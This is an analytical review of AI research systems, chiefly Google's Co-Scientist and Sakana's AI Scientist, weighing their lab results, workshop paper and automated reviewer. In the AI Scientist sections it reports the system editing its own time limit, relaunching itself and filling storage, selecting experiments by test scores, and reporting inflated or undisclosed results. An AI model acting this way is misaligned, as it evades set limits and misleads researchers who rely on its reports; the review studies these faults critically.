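Every hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200. One rated 1,400 should beat a new one 76% of the time. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and an upset moves more points than an expected win. With a common chess setting, the higher-rated hypothesis here would gain about 8 points by winning and lose about 24 by losing.

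In Co-Scientist, Gemini compares hypotheses in pairs and picks the better one. It simulates a debate of several turns before choosing between leading hypotheses, and makes a quicker comparison for the rest.

Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on 203 research goals, most of them biomedical, and divided each run into ten equal periods. The best hypotheses from later periods had higher ratings than those from earlier ones. The researchers take this as evidence that more test-time compute produces better hypotheses.

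The tournament ratings are weak evidence because versions of the same model wrote the hypotheses, criticised them and judged the matches. The meta-review step adds the criticisms to the prompts for writing new hypotheses, so later hypotheses have an advantage with this judge whether or not they are closer to the truth. Ratings are also relative, so the winner among a hundred wrong hypotheses might be rated just as highly.

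A check on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, gives the Elo ratings some support. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and taking the top-rated answer to each question gave an accuracy of 78.4%. So the judge can tell better answers from worse ones when experts already know the answer, but this result doesn't show whether it can do so for a hypothesis that nobody has tested.

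### Comparisons with experts and other models

Seven biomedical researchers wrote 15 difficult research goals and gave their best guess at a solution to each. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually earned higher Elo ratings than the experts' guesses and the answers of five other models. But Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that two newer reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using much less computing and time. This is important because each was a single model without a team of agents or a tournament.

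When Co-Scientist refined an expert's guess, the result ended up with a higher rating, by the system's own measure, than the hypotheses it had produced alone. This suggests that the expert's idea helped, though Gottweis and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

The researchers then judged the outputs for 11 of the 15 goals without knowing which model had produced them. They ranked Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist's mean rank was 2.36, the best of the four. Its hypotheses also had the best average ratings for novelty (3.64) and impact (3.09) on a five-point scale.

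Co-Scientist's lead in the ranking is tiny. Its average rank was 2.36, and the other three systems averaged about 2.55, since ranks from 1 to 4 must average 2.5. If the experts had ranked the outputs at random, Co-Scientist would have got 2.36 or better about 40% of the time. The other three systems were OpenAI's o1 and two versions of Gemini 2.0, so the experts never compared Co-Scientist with the two models that had come close to it on Elo. Gottweis and colleagues say the samples are too small for reliable conclusions.

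### What each agent contributed

Supplementary Note 3 reports ablations, some on GPQA and others on 200 examples from recent biology preprints, where the task is to rediscover a paper's hypothesis without seeing the paper. In the table, AUC is the chance that a reviewer scores a correct hypothesis above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Part | Measure | Without it | With it |
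|---|---|---|---|
| Web search in Reflection | Novelty score of already published ideas (lower is right) | 6.14 | 2.38 |
| Web search in Reflection | Correctness score of the same ideas (higher is right) | 7.4 | 8.46 |
| Web search in Reflection | AUC on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Evolution | Accuracy on GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Evolution | Quality of the best hypothesis, out of 10, on the preprints | 4.7 | 5.6 |
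| Meta-review | AUC on the preprints | 0.521 | 0.597 |
| Meta-review | AUC on GPQA | 0.629 | 0.634 |

The web search tool has the biggest effect. Without it, Reflection classified published ideas as new. In this test the search could find the published papers, so the test mostly measured whether the system could look something up. That ability is still useful because it can keep a scientist from spending a year on somebody else's finding.

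Gottweis and colleagues call Evolution's refinement a critical driver of quality, but their numbers don't fully support that. The gain of 4.5 percentage points on GPQA has a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11, so there may be no gain. They calculated it only from the 134 questions, out of 150, where a revised answer ranked first. The interval for the gain on the preprints runs from 0.05 to 1.7 points.

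The reviewers' low AUC is a bigger concern. On the preprints, the closest thing here to real research, Reflection's full reviews separated right from wrong hypotheses barely better than chance, and Meta-review raised the AUC only to about 0.6. However, the debate prompt helped Ranking choose between strong hypotheses and almost removed a bias towards the hypothesis listed second in the prompt.

None of these ablations tested a single model with the same total computing as the full system, or varied how often a person stepped in. They provide evidence about tools and prompts but don't measure how much the system gained from choosing its own next steps.

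### Leukaemia: eight single drugs

For the first laboratory test, the researchers restricted Co-Scientist to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. The system scored roughly 40,700 drug-cancer pairs from 1 to 5, and about 1,800 got a 4 or a 5. The researchers kept only those high-scoring pairs in which the drug's target had at least a 99% probability of being a gene that the cancer cells need to survive, according to DepMap, a public database of such genes. Oncologists then picked five of the 30 top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia.

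Of the five drugs, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect.

Binimetinib was the strongest. Its IC50, the concentration that cuts cell viability by half, was as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia lines and much higher in TK6, a line of non-cancerous blood cells. The fourth leukaemia line did not respond. An earlier clinical trial had already tested binimetinib alone in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, with limited success. Co-Scientist suggested using it in untreated patients instead. But when the researchers later gave the system a detailed clinical framework, it recommended the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments, a group much closer to the one in the earlier trial.

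The second test was a better measure of originality. The researchers asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence in this leukaemia, and gave the system no DepMap scores or expert feedback. Gottweis and colleagues describe the proposals as autonomous and "without oversight", but experts again reviewed the list and picked three drugs to test. KIRA6 worked, but nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect on MOLM-13, the line for which the paper gives their results.

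Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KIRA6 was 18 times more potent in one leukaemia line than in the TK6 control. The other lines look different:

| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) | Sensitivity compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 18 times more sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | 1.25 times more sensitive |
| TK6 (control) | 180 | – |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | 4.8 times less sensitive |
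| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | 9.7 times less sensitive |

In two of the four leukaemia lines, a dose large enough to halve the cancer cells' viability would have damaged the control cells more. A third line was about as sensitive as the control.

Co-Scientist's proposal had also named MOLM-13 as the target cell line, on the reasoning that the FLT3-ITD mutation in these cells puts their protein production under particular stress. MOLM-13 was the least sensitive line of all. The result fell within the 100 to 10,000 nanomolar range the system had suggested testing, so it was roughly right about potency in that line, but it was wrong about selectivity, which matters more for a drug. After the experiment, the researchers used the data to form a new hypothesis, which may be true, that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a.

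KIRA6 is also an odd example of repurposing. The paper's glossary defines a repurposing candidate as an existing drug with an established safety profile, but according to Co-Scientist's own proposal, KIRA6 has never been through clinical trials.

Whether four successes out of eight is impressive depends on how often other drugs would have worked, which these experiments did not measure. The controls were the TK6 line and wells without the drug. They did not include drugs that an oncologist had chosen without Co-Scientist, or drugs picked at random from the same list. Many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish. If 40% of the plausible candidates did so, five picked at random would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least three that worked.

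The DepMap check makes the first test even harder to interpret. A drug that blocks something cells need to survive will often kill cells, and the check did not exclude genes that every type of cell needs. The three successes may therefore be due partly to a database lookup and partly to the oncologists who chose five drugs from thirty.

### Leukaemia: seven combinations

The researchers also tested seven of the system's proposed drug combinations in two leukaemia cell lines. A combination is synergistic if the drugs do more together than their separate effects would predict.

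| Combination | Synergy in MOLM-13? | Synergy in KG-1a? |
|---|---|---|
| Selinexor + palbociclib | Yes | Yes |
| Selinexor + SNDX-5613 + JNJ-64619178 | Yes | Yes |
| Selinexor + JNJ-64619178 | Yes | Mixed |
| SNDX-5613 + JNJ-64619178 | Yes | Mixed |
| Olaparib + JQ1 + MSA-2 | Yes | No |
| Pinometostat + venetoclax | Mixed | Yes |
| Sulfasalazine + CB-839 | No | No |

Eight of the 14 results were synergistic, three were mixed and three were not synergistic. Two combinations were synergistic in both cell lines. Venetoclax and SNDX-5613 already have US approval for some patients with this leukaemia, so part of the search was for new combinations that include known treatments.

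For pairs, the researchers calculated a combination index:

CI = d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂

Here d₁ and d₂ are the doses in the mixture that produce a certain effect, and D₁ and D₂ are the doses of each drug that would produce the same effect alone. If 10 units of one drug and 20 of another together have the same effect as 40 units of the first or 80 of the second, the index is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An index below 1 counts as synergy.

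The triple combinations had an easier test. For each pair of doses of the first two drugs, the researchers tried every dose of the third and displayed the most favourable interaction. Measurements of cell survival are noisy, so the best of several tends to overstate the real interaction. One of their two measures was also lenient, because it compares the mixture only with the best single drug. Suppose one drug kills 40% of the cells and another kills 50%. If they act independently, together they should kill 70%. A mixture that kills 65% would pass on the lenient measure but fail on the other, which compares it with the 70%.

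As with the single drugs, the researchers did not test combinations chosen by human experts or at random. All of this evidence comes from cells in dishes, and Gottweis and colleagues warn that even strong results of this kind do not guarantee that a treatment will work in patients.

### Liver fibrosis: a comparison with a scientist's choices

The liver study is more informative because it includes a comparison with human choices. Liver fibrosis is scarring from long-term damage, and few treatments exist. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how epigenetic changes might contribute to the disease. Epigenetic changes are chemical changes that affect which genes a cell uses without altering the DNA sequence.

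Co-Scientist proposed blocking three kinds of protein: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. For comparison, one of the scientists read the literature and chose two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4. The team tested drugs against all five targets on tiny lab-grown liver tissues, to which they added a signalling protein that causes scarring.

Drugs against two of the system's three targets prevented fibrosis without harming the tissue. All three BRD4 drugs worked, as did vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that blocks HDACs. The DNMT1 drug failed and was toxic. Drugs against the human scientist's two targets also failed. Vorinostat prevented 91% of the changes that the scarring signal caused in how the cells packed their DNA. Three drugs that the team already knew to be effective against fibrosis also worked, which suggests the tissue model was sound.

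Two of Co-Scientist's three targets succeeded and neither of the two human-selected targets did, which is a small difference. If success didn't depend on who chose the targets, both successful ones would still be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. The human-selected targets also came from only one person, a senior member of the team. In a convincing trial, several liver specialists would submit ranked lists, and laboratory staff would test the same number of targets from each without knowing who had proposed them.

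The system also recommended experiments to find out how the drugs worked, including measuring gene activity in single cells and mapping which stretches of DNA were accessible. The team used these methods, which are standard in such a laboratory, on more than 600,000 cells. The tissues contained no immune cells, which play a large part in liver disease.

### Phage tails: finding a known answer

The third test required no new experiment. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a shell that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to the bacterium. The tail largely determines which bacteria a phage can infect. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, known as cf-PICIs, make their own shells but no tails. José Penadés and Tiago Costa's group at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had got into many different species.

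Their experiments had already answered the question, but the results were not yet published. The shells pick up tails from various phages, and each kind of tail lets them into other bacteria. The group gave Co-Scientist the question and some background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with diverse phage tails to widen their host range. Penadés and colleagues described the comparison in *Cell* in 2025, alongside a paper on the experiments.

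Because the result was unpublished, Gemini could not have memorised it. But the people who posed the question already knew that it was worth asking and that it had a good answer, and choosing such a question is a large part of research. The result is also only one case. The rediscovery test on preprints gives a better idea of typical performance, and in that test the best hypotheses averaged 5.6 out of 10 for quality.

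### Had earlier papers already given the answers away?

Critics soon pointed out that much of this was already in the literature. In March 2025 the journalist Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* that the material for the phage test had included a 2023 paper from Penadés's own group. That paper's title already describes these elements as stealing phage tails to spread. The remaining step was to recognize that the tails could come from phages outside the infected cell, including phages of other species.

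Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that Co-Scientist had put them together. He added that other AI systems had failed to find the answer. His group had known the 2023 result better than anyone, and had assumed that the shells could use only tails made in the same cell. The system may have succeeded partly because it did not make that assumption.

Le Page also quoted Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, who objected that the liver drugs were already known to act against fibrosis. Guan and colleagues partly accept this for vorinostat. They cite earlier studies in which it made scar-forming liver cells less active and reduced fibrosis in rodents, but they call this evidence very limited and say that nobody had considered the drug as a treatment for liver fibrosis. The case for novelty is weaker for BRD4, because a 2015 *PNAS* paper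 by Ning Ding and colleagues, "BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis", had already reported results in mice.

The critics are right about novelty, and Gottweis and colleagues' word for the phage result, "independently", is too strong. But the suggestions could still be valuable. The scientist who chose the rival liver targets also worked from published papers, and both of those targets failed, even though one had supporting evidence from mice. Picking the right lead from thousands of papers is valuable even if every lead is already in print. It takes skill in reading and judging, and doesn't require the system to act in the world.

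### Who did what

| Stage | System | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Turned each goal into criteria | Picked all three problems; limited the first leukaemia search to approved drugs and the liver search to epigenetics |
| Hypothesis | Proposed and ranked drugs, targets and a phage mechanism | Applied the DepMap check; picked 5 leukaemia drugs from 30, then 3 from a second list; selected three liver hypotheses from the top of the ranking |
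| Choice of experiment | Suggested cell lines, doses and types of measurement | Settled the protocols; added the two rival liver targets |
| Execution | Nothing in the laboratory | All laboratory work |
| Analysis | Applied the researchers' clinical framework to binimetinib | Processed and interpreted the data; explained the unexpected KIRA6 results |
| What to report or try next | Suggested follow-up studies in its proposals | Decided what to test further and what to publish |

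For the leukaemia study, Gottweis and colleagues estimate that an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours reviewing the output. The other two studies took similar amounts of time. These figures exclude the laboratory work and the experts' years of training. The oncologists were closer to collaborators than approvers, because they applied their own criteria to the list, such as whether a drug acts on several disease processes at once.

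Co-Scientist is easily agentic in the loose product sense, since it has seven components called agents. It meets LawZero's three pillars of agency to differing degrees. Gemini gives it considerable intelligence. It is goal-directed in that it pursues whatever goal the scientist sets, and its tournament favours hypotheses that serve that goal. Its affordances are narrow. It can search the web, query databases, run specialised models such as AlphaFold and write text, but it cannot order a chemical or start an experiment, and laboratory results enter a run only if a person adds them.

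Co-Scientist works autonomously, but only at the hypothesis stage. It chooses each search, review or match unsupervised for hours or days, then stops and waits for a scientist.

A non-agentic design could copy much of this structure, with LawZero's Explainer and Predictor replacing the agents that write and review hypotheses. Nobody has tested whether its proposals would be as good, but its scores would be easier to check. Co-Scientist gave the KIRA6 proposal 4 out of 5, and no laboratory result can show that a 4 was too high. A Predictor would have given the probability that MOLM-13 cells are more sensitive to KIRA6 than the control cells are. After enough such predictions, researchers could count how often the system was right.

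## Sakana's AI Scientist: what full automation of a paper produced

Co-Scientist produces a ranked list of hypotheses and leaves the experiments to people, while The AI Scientist also runs the experiments and writes the paper. It needs no robots or technicians because it works on machine learning, where an experiment is usually a program that trains a neural network and measures the network's performance.

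Sakana AI and its academic partners introduced version 1 in the preprint *The AI Scientist* (2024), and version 2 followed in April 2025. The *Nature* paper *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

### Version 1: variations on a template

Version 1 needs a template, which is a working program, written by a person, that trains a small model on a standard dataset. One template trains diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise, on sets of points that form simple shapes such as a circle or a dinosaur. The system then goes through four phases:

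1. **Ideas.** The prompt tells a language model that it is an ambitious PhD student and asks for variations on the template. Each idea comes with an experimental plan and the model's own scores for interest, feasibility and novelty. The model searches a database of papers up to ten times and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. **Experiments.** A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments in a row. If a program crashes, Aider gets the error message and tries again, up to four times. The results go into a journal that informs the next experiment.
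3. **Writing.** Aider fills in a blank conference paper section by section and searches the literature for references.
4. **Review.** A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, scores the finished paper.

In one run, the system proposed splitting the noise-removing network into two branches, one for the overall shape and one for local detail. This reduced the error by 12.8% on the dinosaur shape. On another shape, the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the manuscript described as a "3.3% improvement". The manuscript also named the wrong graphics chips, and a coding mistake meant the "local" branch received no extra detail. In their supplement, Lu and colleagues suggest that the method probably worked for a different reason from the one the manuscript gave. They compare the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it succeeded.

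A paper cost about $10 to $15. A run of some 50 ideas took around 12 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

### Version 2: a tree of experiments

Version 2 starts from a broad topic and writes its code from scratch. Its experiments go through four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations.

Each stage grows a tree in which every node is one experiment, with its plan, code, results and charts. A language model writes the code, and the scaffold runs it for up to an hour. Another model inspects the charts. If the code crashes or a chart is misleading, the scaffold marks the node as buggy. The system then extends several nodes at once, repairing buggy ones or improving good ones. At the end of the stage, a model picks the best node as the starting point for the next stage. For the workshop test described below, the four stages were limited to 21, 12, 12 and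 12 nodes. Producing a paper takes from several hours to about 15 hours.

The scaffold moves between stages by fixed rules. For example, the first stage ends when a prototype runs, and the last two end when the budget runs out. Within those rules, language models decide what to test, how to test it and which results to build on. The system has much more autonomy than Co-Scientist because experimental results shape its next step without a person having to enter them.

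The system's freedom to write and run code also caused problems. In one run its code kept relaunching itself, and in another it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran out of time, the system sometimes tried to edit the time limit instead of speeding up the program. LawZero worries about systems that work around their limits to complete a task, and these are small, harmless examples. Lu and colleagues recommend running the system in strict isolation, but add that the same freedom let it find and fix a bug in one of their own templates.

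### The Automated Reviewer

Lu and colleagues could not ask people to review hundreds of papers, so they built the Automated Reviewer from OpenAI's o4-mini. It writes five separate reviews following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, then combines the reviews into one decision.

They tested it on human-written papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, and compared its decisions with the conference's. Their human benchmark was an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees independently judged the same submissions. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on papers that deserved acceptance and on papers that deserved rejection, so guessing gives 50%.

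| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 66% | 73% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 65% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 63% | 52% | 17% |

The 2025 papers are the better test because they appeared after o4-mini's training data ended.

The Automated Reviewer matches human reviewers on balanced accuracy, but it accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. The human committee made the opposite mistake, rejecting many papers that another committee liked. The program's leniency is a serious weakness in a reviewer of machine-written papers, because the main danger is accepting bad papers that look good.

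Sakana AI also emphasises that the reviewer scored higher than people on F1, 0.62 to 0.49. F1 combines the share of acceptances that were right with the share of good papers found. But the score tends to be higher when the pool contains a larger share of good papers, and ICLR had accepted 35% of the older papers in the test, against 27% in the NeurIPS experiment. A program that accepted all the ICLR papers would have scored 0.52, also higher than the human committee. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the different pools make the comparison inexact.

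The results also depend heavily on the model and the prompt. In tests reported in the supplement, a reviewer built on GPT-4o rejected 88% of the papers ICLR had accepted, while one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of those ICLR had rejected. Telling o4-mini to reject when unsure brought its two error rates to 18% and 41%, much closer to the human pattern. Lu and colleagues did not adopt the instruction because it barely changed the balanced accuracy.

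Researchers disagree about AI reviewing in general. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial in which a different system reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main track of the AAAI-26 conference. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred its reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues from its own experiments that today's AI systems should not produce reviews. The AAAI result is encouraging, but a review can be very useful to an author even if its score is a poor measure of the paper's quality.

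### The workshop test

Human reviewers judged manuscripts produced by version 2 at the ICLR 2025 workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which focuses on unexpected failures of deep learning. With the organisers' permission, the developers submitted three of the 43 manuscripts. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing them.

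One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two manuscripts fell short of the threshold. The developers withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand. The organisers said they would most likely have accepted it, but Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) notes that the organisers skipped the final review step, at which they could still have rejected it.

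The paper was about compositional generalization, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Someone who can add and multiply can work out (3 + 4) × 2 without having seen it before, but neural networks are often poor at this. The system proposed penalising a network during training whenever its representation changed a lot from one symbol to the next. It tested this on made-up arithmetic problems with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. The penalty did not help much and sometimes made results worse.

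This workshop welcomed negative results, and Sakana AI defends the choice by arguing that science suffers when failures go unpublished. That is true, but an unreliable system can also produce negative results more easily than positive ones. If a good idea fails because of a bug, the paper looks much the same as if the idea were bad.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, describe several errors that they found in the paper:

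- About 57% of the test problems had also appeared in the training data. The test therefore partly measured memory, which is a serious flaw in a study of generalization.
- The paper credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors.
- One caption misread a chart, and the text contradicted another chart about which network did better.
- The description of the penalty was misleading. A reader might think it applied to the network's hidden state, the memory it carries from symbol to symbol. In fact it applied to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each input symbol.

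At least one reviewer seems to have misunderstood the penalty in this way. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described a penalty on the hidden state and called the idea interesting. Another, who gave it a 6, chose a confidence rating indicating that they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

The developers concluded that one of their three manuscripts was good enough for a workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions, and that none was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. At the workshop's rate, three typical submissions would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and about two would get in on average. One acceptance out of three is therefore slightly below average for this workshop, although a program writing a passable paper from start to finish was new in 2025.

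### Picking the best of many

The three manuscripts were not a random sample. People selected them in several steps, and the supplement gives the numbers:

| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional generalization | 25 | 8 | 24 | Yes |
| Errors in training labels | The same 25 | 6 | 7 | No |
| Detecting crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 | No |

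The 2025 preprint gave a smaller number of ideas, about 40 in total.

People checked whether the ideas suited the workshop and were feasible, whether the code ran and tested the hypothesis, and whether the manuscript had broken citations or missing figures. For the pest paper, they also changed the prompt to favour real-world subjects, chose several datasets, and picked the one idea out of 136 that matched the pest dataset.

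Lu and colleagues argue that the selection only saved money, since the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with many worse ones. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that the system can write such a paper, but it leaves open how often it does so. Suppose each write-up has a probability p of being good enough, and people always recognise a good one. The chance of finding at least one among n write-ups is

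1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each write-up has only a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 24 succeeds is 71%. The real figure would be lower, because write-ups of the same idea tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Still, the workshop result is compatible with a system that fails most of the time.

Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one successful paper, not how often it would. They compare their role to that of a professor who decides which student's work is ready to submit. The comparison is fair, but that decision is part of research, and here people made it. To measure the system's own success rate, the developers could have submitted manuscripts picked at random or by the Automated Reviewer.

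*CodeScientist* (2025), which describes another automated system, gives a better idea of how often such systems succeed. The system ran 250 experiments on 50 ideas and reported 19 discoveries. Of these, 13 satisfied at least two of the three outside reviewers who read the papers. Six of those 13 held up when an expert checked the code and reran experiments with more data, or about one discovery for every 40 experiments.

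King wants AI scientists to be judged partly by how much human scientific work remains hidden in the result. For the successful workshop paper, the record looks like this:

| Stage | System | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Narrowed the theme to a specific problem | Chose the workshop and supplied its theme |
| Hypothesis | Proposed 25 ideas, including this one | Picked it from the 25 |
| Choice of experiment | Designed the tests and chose the measures | Built the four stages into the scaffold and set the budget |
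| Execution | Wrote and ran all the code, in eight attempts | Picked one of the eight |
| Analysis | Drew the charts and interpreted the results | Checked the code and found the overlap in the data |
| What to report or try next | Chose which experiments to build on and wrote 24 manuscripts | Picked one of the 24, submitted it and withdrew it |

Nobody edited the code, results or text during a run, so "fully AI-generated" is accurate for the manuscript. People did make selections between runs, and at least three of the *Nature* paper's authors read many generated papers to choose the submissions.

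In LawZero's design, scaffold code could run experiments like these, but something would still have to write each new program. Writing programs was most of what the language models did in Sakana's system.

### Better models, better scores

Lu and colleagues compared papers generated with different underlying models, from early versions of GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Papers from newer models tended to get higher scores from the Automated Reviewer, and release date explained about half of the variation in scores. On average, papers from the most recent models came close to the borderline for workshop acceptance.

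The supplement's results for version 1 show the effect of the choice of model more clearly, because they compare four models on the same three templates with the same scaffold. On the reviewer's scale, a score of 4 is a borderline rejection at a top conference and 5 is a borderline acceptance.

| Model | Papers completed, from 154 ideas | Mean score on each template |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81 | 2.9 to 3.4 |
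| GPT-4o | 43 | 2.6 to 2.8 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 79 | 2.6 to 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66 | 1.1 to 1.3 |

All four models had the same tools and the same freedom to act, so the differences must come from the models, including how well they worked with the scaffold. GPT-4o, for instance, often failed to finish a paper because it struggled with LaTeX, the typesetting language.

Sakana AI calls the trend over time a "scaling law", but that term is too strong. Each point on the chart is an average of only three or six papers, and the fitted line pools both versions of the system. The judge also scores only the finished paper, so newer models may score higher partly because they write better. Still, replacing the model clearly made a large difference without giving the system more autonomy.

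Increasing test-time compute from 4 experiments to 32 also helped, raising the average score by less than a point on a ten-point scale. The test used six papers, two for each of three ideas. The chart lists a sample size of 30 because the reviewer scored each paper five times, which reduces the noise in the scores but adds no papers. A larger budget also gives the system more results to pick from. If a person had approved every step without changing anything, the system would have built the same tree of experiments, but more slowly.

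Because the model is important, LawZero might get some of the same gains from a non-agentic model with the same knowledge. But the newer models in the comparison include reasoning models such as o3, which OpenAI trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. LawZero would have to match them without that kind of training.

### Independent tests

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested version 1 on a subject Sakana AI had not prepared, reducing the energy use of recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products). They wrote a template and two starting ideas, and the system added ten more.

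Five of the 12 experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. Some of the others ran but did not test what they were meant to. One was supposed to compare four settings but used the same setting every time. In another, an "energy-efficient" method cut training time from 116 seconds to 115 but used more memory.

The system classified all 12 ideas as new, although several were well known, including micro-batching, which trains a model on a few examples at a time. Beel and colleagues blame the literature search, which matched keywords but did not assess how the papers related to the idea. Of the seven finished manuscripts, four contained wrong or invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The manuscripts typically cited only five sources.

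The seven papers cost $42 in total, or $6 each, and each took about 3.5 hours of human work. Most of that time went into writing the template, so the hours would fall with practice. Beel and colleagues compare the output to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but they call this level of automation remarkable at the price.

Beel and colleagues tested only one template, one dataset and one model, GPT-4o. But the failure rate was no worse than in Sakana AI's own runs, where GPT-4o completed papers for only 28% of its ideas. Version 2 removed the template, which Beel and colleagues had seen as a major limit on the system's autonomy. The novelty check can also err in the other direction, since a good idea may look unremarkable at first. Lu and colleagues mention one generated idea that closely resembled work a human team later executed better and published in a physics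 journal.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for subtler faults in version 2 and in a similar system called Agent Laboratory. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Version 2's coding model had been withdrawn by its maker, so they had to replace it, and the original system might behave somewhat differently.

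Their most important finding concerns selective reporting. In machine learning, researchers train a method on one part of the data, tune it on a second, and measure its final performance on a third, the test set. They should use the test set only once, because otherwise they may pick a method that was merely lucky. If they test 32 methods that each get 70% of answers right on average, using a separate set of 1,000 questions for each, the luckiest will score about 73%.

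Version 2 gives the test results to the model that selects experiments. To check whether this affects the selection, Luo and colleagues gave version 2 five candidate experiments and then reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and tuning results had the best test score. Version 2 never picked that candidate before the change, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory showed a weaker form of the same bias.

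Other faults were less clear-cut. When version 2 could see the best previous scores on a set of benchmarks, the share of easy benchmarks among its choices rose from 18% to 47%. The researchers also corrupted some of the test labels so that honest methods could get at most about 70% or 80% right, but version 2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. In five of the runs, including those three, it had used only part of the data or made up its own, and the papers did not always mention this. It had not trained on the test set. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system deliberately chose flattering measures.

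Such faults are hard to see in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect them in a set of projects, half of which contained a fault. The researchers had planted some of the faults. The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, no better than guessing, and 74% with the code and logs. The Automated Reviewer reads only the paper, so its scores are weak evidence of whether the experiments were sound.

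The problem persisted in June 2026. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a particle-physics paper in which version 2 reported using two standard programs for simulating collisions, but its code fitted a simple formula to data it had generated itself. The same work introduces SAGE, a newer system that diagnoses failed experiments and tries to repair them. Across 12 topics, an AI judge gave SAGE 52.0 points, compared with 48.2 for version 2. SAGE more often got its experiments to run, but its analysis of results remained weak.

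Lu and colleagues concede most of these faults. They advise readers to treat the system's papers as hints of ideas worth following up, rather than take them at face value. They expect better models to solve many of the coding and debugging problems, but are less confident about scientific judgement, such as telling a bug from a discovery, or about truly original hypotheses.

### Systems that passed a higher bar

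Two other systems submitted papers to ICLR 2025 workshops at around the same time, both with more human help. People wrote the related-work sections for AutoScience's Carl and edited other parts. Carl's papers got into a track with lower standards, even though their average scores amounted to a rejection. People steered the experiments and made the figures for Intology's Zochi.

Zochi later met a much higher standard. Luo and colleagues note that one of its papers was accepted to the main conference of ACL 2025, a leading venue for research on language processing. But experts had to approve Zochi's work before the experiments, before the writing, and at the end. The system with more human supervision therefore got the better result. This does not prove that the supervision was responsible, because Zochi also had a different scaffold, and its code is not public. Still, it shows that a system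 can produce a main-conference paper without being fully automated.

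## Laboratory systems: who chose, ran and interpreted the experiments

The AI Scientist can test an idea by running a program, but experiments in biology and chemistry require physical work, such as growing cells or mixing powders. Developers have handled this in three ways. Robin leaves the bench work to people and analyses the data they produce. Kosmos works only on existing data. In a laboratory that OpenAI set up with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, robots carry out experiments that a language model designs.

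### Robin: a glaucoma drug for another eye disease

Dry age-related macular degeneration is a leading cause of blindness in rich countries and has few treatments. A layer of cells behind the retina, the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), swallows and digests worn-out fragments of the light-sensitive cells. This process, a form of phagocytosis, works less well in people with the disease. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025), the preprint that preceded the *Nature* article, describes how the system searched for a drug to improve this process. The only scientific input at the start was the name of the disease.

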